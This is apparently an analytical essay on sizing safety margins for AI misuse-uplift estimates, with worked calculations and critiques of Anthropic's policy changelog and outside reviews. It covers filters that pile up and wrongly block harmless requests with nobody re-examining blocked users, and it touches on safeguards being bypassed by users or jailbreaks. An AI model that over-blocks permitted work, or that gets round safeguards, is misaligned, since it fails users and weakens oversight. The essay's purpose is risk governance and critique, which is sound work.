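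A laboratory study of how well the help carries over to practical work could do more. If it narrowed the transfer spread from 2 to 1.3 and left the median at 0.7, the 95th percentile would fall to about 4.7, low enough to permit ordinary safeguards. But if the study found that the help carries over fully, with a median of 1.0 and the same narrow spread, the 95th percentile would be about 6.7, higher than before the study.

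The developer can work out in advance which results would matter. With a transfer spread of 1.3, ordinary safeguards are enough if the median is 0.75 or less. If the original guesses are right, the study has about a 57% chance of producing a median that low. The developer should announce the cut-off before the study starts, so that it can't decide afterwards that only the narrower spread counts.

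### Correlated errors and guessed numbers

The estimate of 4.7 would be a weak basis for relaxing safeguards, because it depends heavily on the errors being independent. A correlation of just 0.04 between each pair of errors would raise it back to 5. A correlation of 0.2 would raise it to about 6.5, and would raise the original estimate of 5.6 to about 8.3.

Some correlation between the gaps seems likely, because testers who elicit poorly may also underestimate what better tools will add and how much skilled attackers will gain. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, under-elicitation could be a massive common cause of underestimated risk, and its probability would dominate every other parameter in a model that included it. A developer can give the affected gaps a shared cause in the calculation, or at least report the result at several correlations.

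The medians matter just as much. If the developer had guessed 1.15 for elicitation instead of 1.3, the 95th percentile would have been just under 5. Nobody can tell from current evidence which guess is better, so reporting "somewhere around the threshold" is more honest than reporting "5.6", which suggests a precision that the calculation doesn't have. When reasonable changes to the guesses can reverse the decision, the developer has to apply the rule about the burden of proof, which for serious harm means keeping the stricter safeguards.

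A less obvious choice is what the gaps should multiply. The example multiplies the whole uplift of 1.5, but the developer could multiply only the gain of 0.5. The same gaps would then give a 95th percentile of about 3.5, well below the threshold. WHO/IPCS describes a similar problem for chemicals. Suppose a dose raises the share of sick animals from 10% to 20%, and 1% of people already have the disease. The rate in people would rise to 11% if the dose added 10 percentage points, as it did in the animals, but only to 2% if it doubled the rate, which it also did in the animals. WHO/IPCS finds few scientific reasons to prefer either measure.

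Whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference matters for AI because volunteers doing a simplified task succeed far more often than real attackers would. If a model raises volunteers' success rate from 20% to 30%, a group with a 1% chance of success might end up with 1.5%, applying the same ratio, or 11%, adding the same ten percentage points. The second result is 11 times the group's original chance, so a developer that reports only the volunteers' ratio could leave out most of the danger. It should calculate the result both ways and explain its choice.

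### An uncertain threshold and margins counted twice

The threshold of 5 is also uncertain, since it comes from a guess that the yearly chance of an attack without AI is 1 in 50,000. If the threshold has a spread of 2, it could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 10. The chance that the model exceeds it then rises from about 7% to about 10%. To keep 95% coverage, the developer would need a larger margin, treating the estimate as 6.7 instead of 5.6.

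Counting the same uncertainty twice makes the margin too large. Suppose the developer's elicitation gap already allowed for the better prompts and tools that attackers might have in six months. The separate gap for later improvement would then repeat much of that allowance. Removing the separate gap lowers the 95th percentile from 5.6 to 4.4, which is enough to change the decision. Two teams can easily make the same mistake if the people who set the threshold quietly lower it to be safe and the people who run the tests add their own margin.

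Safeguards can also lead to double counting. The EU's Code requires the margin to allow for users bypassing them. If a developer widens the margin to cover bypasses and also requires safeguards that withstand more skilled attackers than it expects, it has allowed for the same failure twice. The simplest remedy is to calculate the uplift without safeguards first, then account for all uncertainty about the safeguards in a separate step.

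### Published risk models

The fictional calculation leaves out how many people attack and how much damage each attack does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the research group SaferAI, includes both by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Experts estimate each factor for AI systems that can solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. A computer then simulates the total many times.

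*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The leading AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated yearly damage in seven of them and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Part of that fall looks like an artefact, because language models supplied most of the estimates and their ranges were often narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the upper tail, where damage is greatest.

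Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. Language models' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk calculated from the experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase calculated from the language models'. The experts also disagreed with one another more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. Calculations are therefore likely to be least reliable for the most capable models, where developers need them most.

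The SaferAI researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also warn that the method probably underestimates the total when rare attacks do most of the damage, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a simpler version in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, with single numbers instead of distributions. They estimate that open public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. The estimate scales with the damage done without AI, which they put at $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range alone, the result varies from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The estimate also leaves out AI's help to defenders. About 73% of the total comes from common attacks such as phishing, and if defenders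 cancelled out all of that, about $18 billion would remain.

Even so, all these figures are far above the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference point, so on this model open access is too risky under any of them. Their result for vetted users is much less secure. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, and whether that looks achievable depends on numbers they chose themselves. A rough model can support a decision when the whole plausible range gives the same answer, but not when the range straddles the threshold, as it does for the fictional developer.

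For biology, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a threshold. Researchers can check a cyber model against recorded attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check against. Anterola and colleagues suggest a future rule that would require stricter safeguards if the 90th percentile of simulated uplift exceeded a set value such as 2. The fictional model, at 4.3, would be well above that. The rule would count only uplift at the stages that currently stop most attackers, such as obtaining materials, and no one has published the estimates needed to apply it.

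They also report that in Anthropic's trials with experts, uplift rose from 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just short of a preset level of 2. The figures came without confidence intervals. If the Opus 4.5 figure had a spread of only 1.2, there would be about a 45% chance that the true uplift was above 2.

### A default factor or a calculation

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that doesn't depend on their dollar estimates. A model would need stricter safeguards once it completes The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, within 100 million tokens. To avoid reacting to a single lucky run, they require the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero. But the bound they chose is above zero after one success, so a single lucky run would still be enough. That may be acceptable for a cautious rule, and the rule is easy for outsiders to check.

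A default factor is similarly easy to check. Suppose a regulator told developers to multiply measured uplift by 4. The fictional developer would get 1.5 × 4 = 6 and apply strict safeguards, the same decision as before. With a factor of 3, it would get 4.5 and apply ordinary safeguards. The choice between 3 and 4 is as much of a guess as any number in the full calculation, but the regulator makes it once, in public, for every developer.

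Using a default protects against a developer that wants a particular answer. The calculation contains four guessed medians, and lowering each by 10% cuts the 95th percentile from 5.6 to 3.7, though each change would be too small for a reviewer to object to. A default is also much quicker than a calculation. Completing one of SaferAI's risk models takes experts up to a month of part-time work, while SecureBio had only 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

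The calculation is better than a fixed factor when the developer has measured some of the gaps, because a fixed factor stays the same whatever the laboratory studies find. The developer can also use the calculation to decide which study to run next, and can set a larger attacker gap for a public model than for one limited to vetted users. These advantages justify the extra effort when strict safeguards would block a lot of useful work.

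Regulators could publish a default median and spread for each gap and let developers replace any default with a value based on data, as toxicologists do with the parts of their factor of 100. A developer with no data would use the published values, which would take a few minutes of arithmetic. A developer with a good laboratory study would change only the median and spread of the transfer gap, so a reviewer would have two numbers to examine instead of eight.

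## When to tighten or relax the margin

The fictional developer's margin rests on guesses, so the developer should expect to revise some of them. For each part of the margin, it needs to state its reason and decide in advance what evidence would change that part. It also needs a review date, a decision-maker outside the product team, and a public record. Otherwise, it can easily drift towards whatever margin is convenient at the time.

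The EU's Code of Practice supplies most of this list. The table compares the list with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| What a revisable margin needs | What the Code requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A reason for each part | A detailed justification, including the safety margin | Whether to justify each part separately |
| Evidence named in advance | The foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail | What evidence would justify relaxing |
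| A review date | Six months for the most capable models, twelve for the company's framework | Some models are exempt |
| An independent decision-maker | An executive who monitors risk and doesn't run research or products | The head of product may still manage the risk |
| A public record | A changelog with reasons, sent to the EU's AI Office | The public gets summaries, and only "as necessary" |

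Measure 7.6 requires developers to update their reports if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for calling the risk acceptable. This can happen when a condition they listed in advance comes true, the model gains new tools, or a similar model is involved in a serious incident or near miss. Better testing methods can also cast doubt on old results. If the developer changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

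Even if none of this happens, developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The exemption for unchanged models looks the weakest, since attackers can get better at using them.

Six months is a long time in cybersecurity. At the AI Security Institute's February 2026 estimate, the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so between two reviews it grows by a factor of

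2^(6 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.4

A developer that reviews its safeguards every six months needs a margin of at least a factor of 2.4 if they are to suit every model it releases before the next review. If progress became twice as fast, the factor would rise to 5.9, and the developer would have to review every three months to bring it back to 2.4.

The Code's examples of grounds for an update are all reasons to think the risk may be higher than the developer believed. A developer may also relax its safeguards, but Measure 7.6 does not require it to check whether they are too strict. This fits the lesson from toxicology that loosening a limit should take more evidence than tightening it, but it also means that no one is obliged to reconsider blocked users' cases.

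### Three reasons to change a margin

Suppose the fictional developer wants to replace its strict safeguards with ordinary ones. Its cautious estimate of uplift is 5.6 and its threshold is 5. It could get the result it wants in three ways:

- A new measurement of this model. A laboratory study shows more precisely how well the model's help carries over to practical work, and the estimate falls to 4.7.
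- A new default for all models. Studies of many models persuade the regulator to lower the default median for that gap from 0.7 to 0.6. The estimate falls to 4.8, and other developers that use the default get lower estimates too.
- A changed protection goal. The developer decides to accept a yearly chance of attack of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The threshold rises to 10, and the estimate stays at 5.6.

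The laboratory study and the change of goal lead to the same safeguards for very different reasons. With an uplift of 5.6, the cautious estimate of the yearly chance of a successful attack is about 1 in 8,900. The laboratory study lowers that estimate to about 1 in 10,600, whereas changing the goal means accepting the 1 in 8,900 chance.

The changed goal would double the risk the developer was willing to impose on people. If the developer announced it as an "updated assessment", people would wrongly conclude that the model was safer than expected. People outside the company have a much stronger claim to a say in this decision than in a measurement, because experts can check a measurement but no test can show that a risk of 1 in 5,000 is acceptable.

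A new measurement usually changes the estimate, while a changed goal changes the threshold, so readers can often tell which one prompted a revision. But the threshold also changes if experts revise their view of how likely an attack is without AI. The developer therefore has to state which kind of revision it is making.

### What Anthropic changed and why

Anthropic publishes a dated changelog for its safety policy, usually with reasons for each revision. The table classifies several of these revisions and the August 2026 change to Fable 5's biology filter, which wasn't a policy change.

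| Date | Change | Stated reason | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months of improvements instead of every three | Frequent tests left teams too little time to improve them | New default |
| October 2024 | A model's ability to spread and survive on its own leads to more tests, not automatically to stricter safeguards | At the level first chosen, this ability didn't need the stricter standard | New default |
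| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few employees wouldn't significantly affect the risk | Narrower goal |
| February 2026 | Stronger security for future models becomes a recommendation for the whole industry | One company acting alone could leave the world less safe | Changed goal |
| August 2026 | The biology filter diverts about 85% fewer queries | A retrained classifier | New measurement, of the filter |

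The change took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under the same standard. Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that its weapons threshold concerned many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft.

The argument is reasonable but has a gap, because one employee who stole the weights and put them online would also give large numbers of people access. The timing is also a problem. The changelog cites no new evidence, so Anthropic could apparently have made the same argument months earlier, when the standard didn't yet apply to any model. In the company's defence, people often discover what a rule requires only when they try to follow it, and Anthropic published both the change and its reason.

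Critics also objected that in March 2025 Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that Opus 4 launched under ASL-3 without the detailed warning tests for ASL-4 that the original promise included. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, and that it couldn't change the policy at will because the board has to approve changes after consulting the company's oversight trust.

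Anthropic disclosed the change, but not prominently. The policy document's changelog says the company had decided not to keep the promise, but the summary on Anthropic's website mentions only its replacement, a commitment to reconsider all the thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level.

Anthropic was more open about its February 2026 rewrite. The previous version had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". In the new version, Anthropic acknowledges that it is departing from that goal and explains why.

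GovAI's researchers first reacted negatively to the rewrite but later came to accept it. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, so leaving its promise to pause in place would have tempted the company to argue that each model added little risk. They preferred honesty about the constraint, and noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguards already in place. But they also think the company had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and they worry that competitors will weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They found no explanation for the removal of radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks, so no one can tell whether Anthropic had learned something about those risks or had decided to accept more of them.

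Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules for relaxing safeguards when a rival doesn't have them. OpenAI's rule requires a public announcement, among other conditions. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. According to GovAI, the 2024 version broadened this to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

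These clauses at least specify the trigger in advance. If a company using one has evidence that attackers can easily switch to the rival's model, that counts as a new measurement, because the company has learned that its own safeguards prevent less than it thought. If it points only to the rival's release, it is accepting more risk because someone else did. Anthropic's current policy also includes a promise to tighten safeguards: if a competitor adopts a significantly better one that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it.

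The change to Fable 5's biology filter is the easiest relaxation to defend. If the retrained classifier still catches as many dangerous requests as before, Anthropic didn't need to decide that the model was less dangerous or that more risk was acceptable.

New information about safeguards can also make past risks look worse. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that a gap in one of its classifiers went unnoticed for eleven months, and then revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The *Risk Report* lists the changes to the company's thresholds in its opening chapter, before the detailed assessment of each risk.

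### A trigger that looks ahead

If a developer waits for test results before it tightens safeguards, it may start too late. Suppose the fictional developer releases a model every three months, each with 20% more uplift than the last, and needs six months to build strict safeguards. It has to start when its estimate reaches

5 ÷ 1.2² ≈ 3.5

If models improved twice as fast, it would have to start at 5 ÷ 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.4. A forecast of faster progress is therefore a reason to tighten the margin even if the current model hasn't changed.

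Anthropic has a threshold that works this way, although it concerns AI speeding up AI research rather than misuse. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

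*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the filing changed over two weeks. The 26 October version included a warning that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, Anthropic added that this had already happened. The day before the declaration, the company published its view that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research.

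Evidence from earlier in the year shows why waiting for an observed doubling would have worked badly. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that the speed-up was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

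The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless given how uncertain the measurement is. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's later estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). A rule that also counts expectations lets a company act while informed people still disagree this much about what has already happened.

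However, outsiders can't easily check an expectation. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models. A company could give such forecasts to an outside reviewer, who could later publish how accurate they were without revealing the details.

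Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. Read literally, the policy may not require that review if Anthropic has met the threshold through its expectations and not through any particular model. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. A developer that copies this design for misuse should write down which safeguards start on a forecast and which wait for a test result.

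External review can improve the record even without a formal trigger. METR reviewed the equivalent section of the February 2026 report and published both its original review and an updated one. The updated review anticipated changes that METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

### How revision goes wrong

One danger is that developers keep widening the margin and never narrow it. If a developer adds a filter after every incident, and each filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests that the others let through, then after ten incidents the filters together block about 5% of harmless requests, even though each addition seemed minor. Frequent tightening can be reasonable because models keep becoming more capable. It is more worrying if safeguards stay the same after a test shows less danger than expected, or if nobody at the company remembers what a particular filter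 is for. At each review, the developer can measure what each filter catches that the others miss, and remove those that catch nothing extra.

Companies may also cut a margin when it becomes inconvenient. One sign is a run of relaxations shortly before launches, for reasons that would have applied equally well a year earlier. A subtler sign is a series of estimates just below a threshold. GovAI reports Anthropic's argument that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences were so burdensome. A single score of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 proves nothing, but repeated results like that would give outsiders good reason to ask for the raw data.

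Anthropic promises to try not to lower the goals in its safety roadmap "simply because we are unable to achieve them", but this promise doesn't cover the thresholds and standards in the policy itself. A stronger rule would apply any relaxed standard only to models that the company hasn't started testing. Under that rule, Opus 4 would have had to meet the older, broader security standard. The rule would sometimes delay correcting a real mistake, so an outside body might need the power to grant exceptions.

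The last danger is that nobody gathers data because the default safeguards are comfortable. A developer whose product sells well under them has little reason to pay for a laboratory study that might show they are too weak. The sign of this problem is that the developer's report contains the same guesses at every review and no plan for a study that could change them.

Regulators can make old evidence count for less. In the worked example, the allowance for later improvement covers the time until the next test and has a median of 1.2 and a spread of 1.5. If the developer skips that test, a regulator could require it to apply the allowance a second time. The central estimate would rise from 1.64 to 1.97 and the combined spread from 3.4 to about 3.6, so the cautious estimate would go from 5.6 to

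1.97 × 3.65 ≈ 7.2

A developer whose model was well below the threshold could then need stricter safeguards just because it stopped testing, so it has a reason to keep testing even when it likes its existing results.
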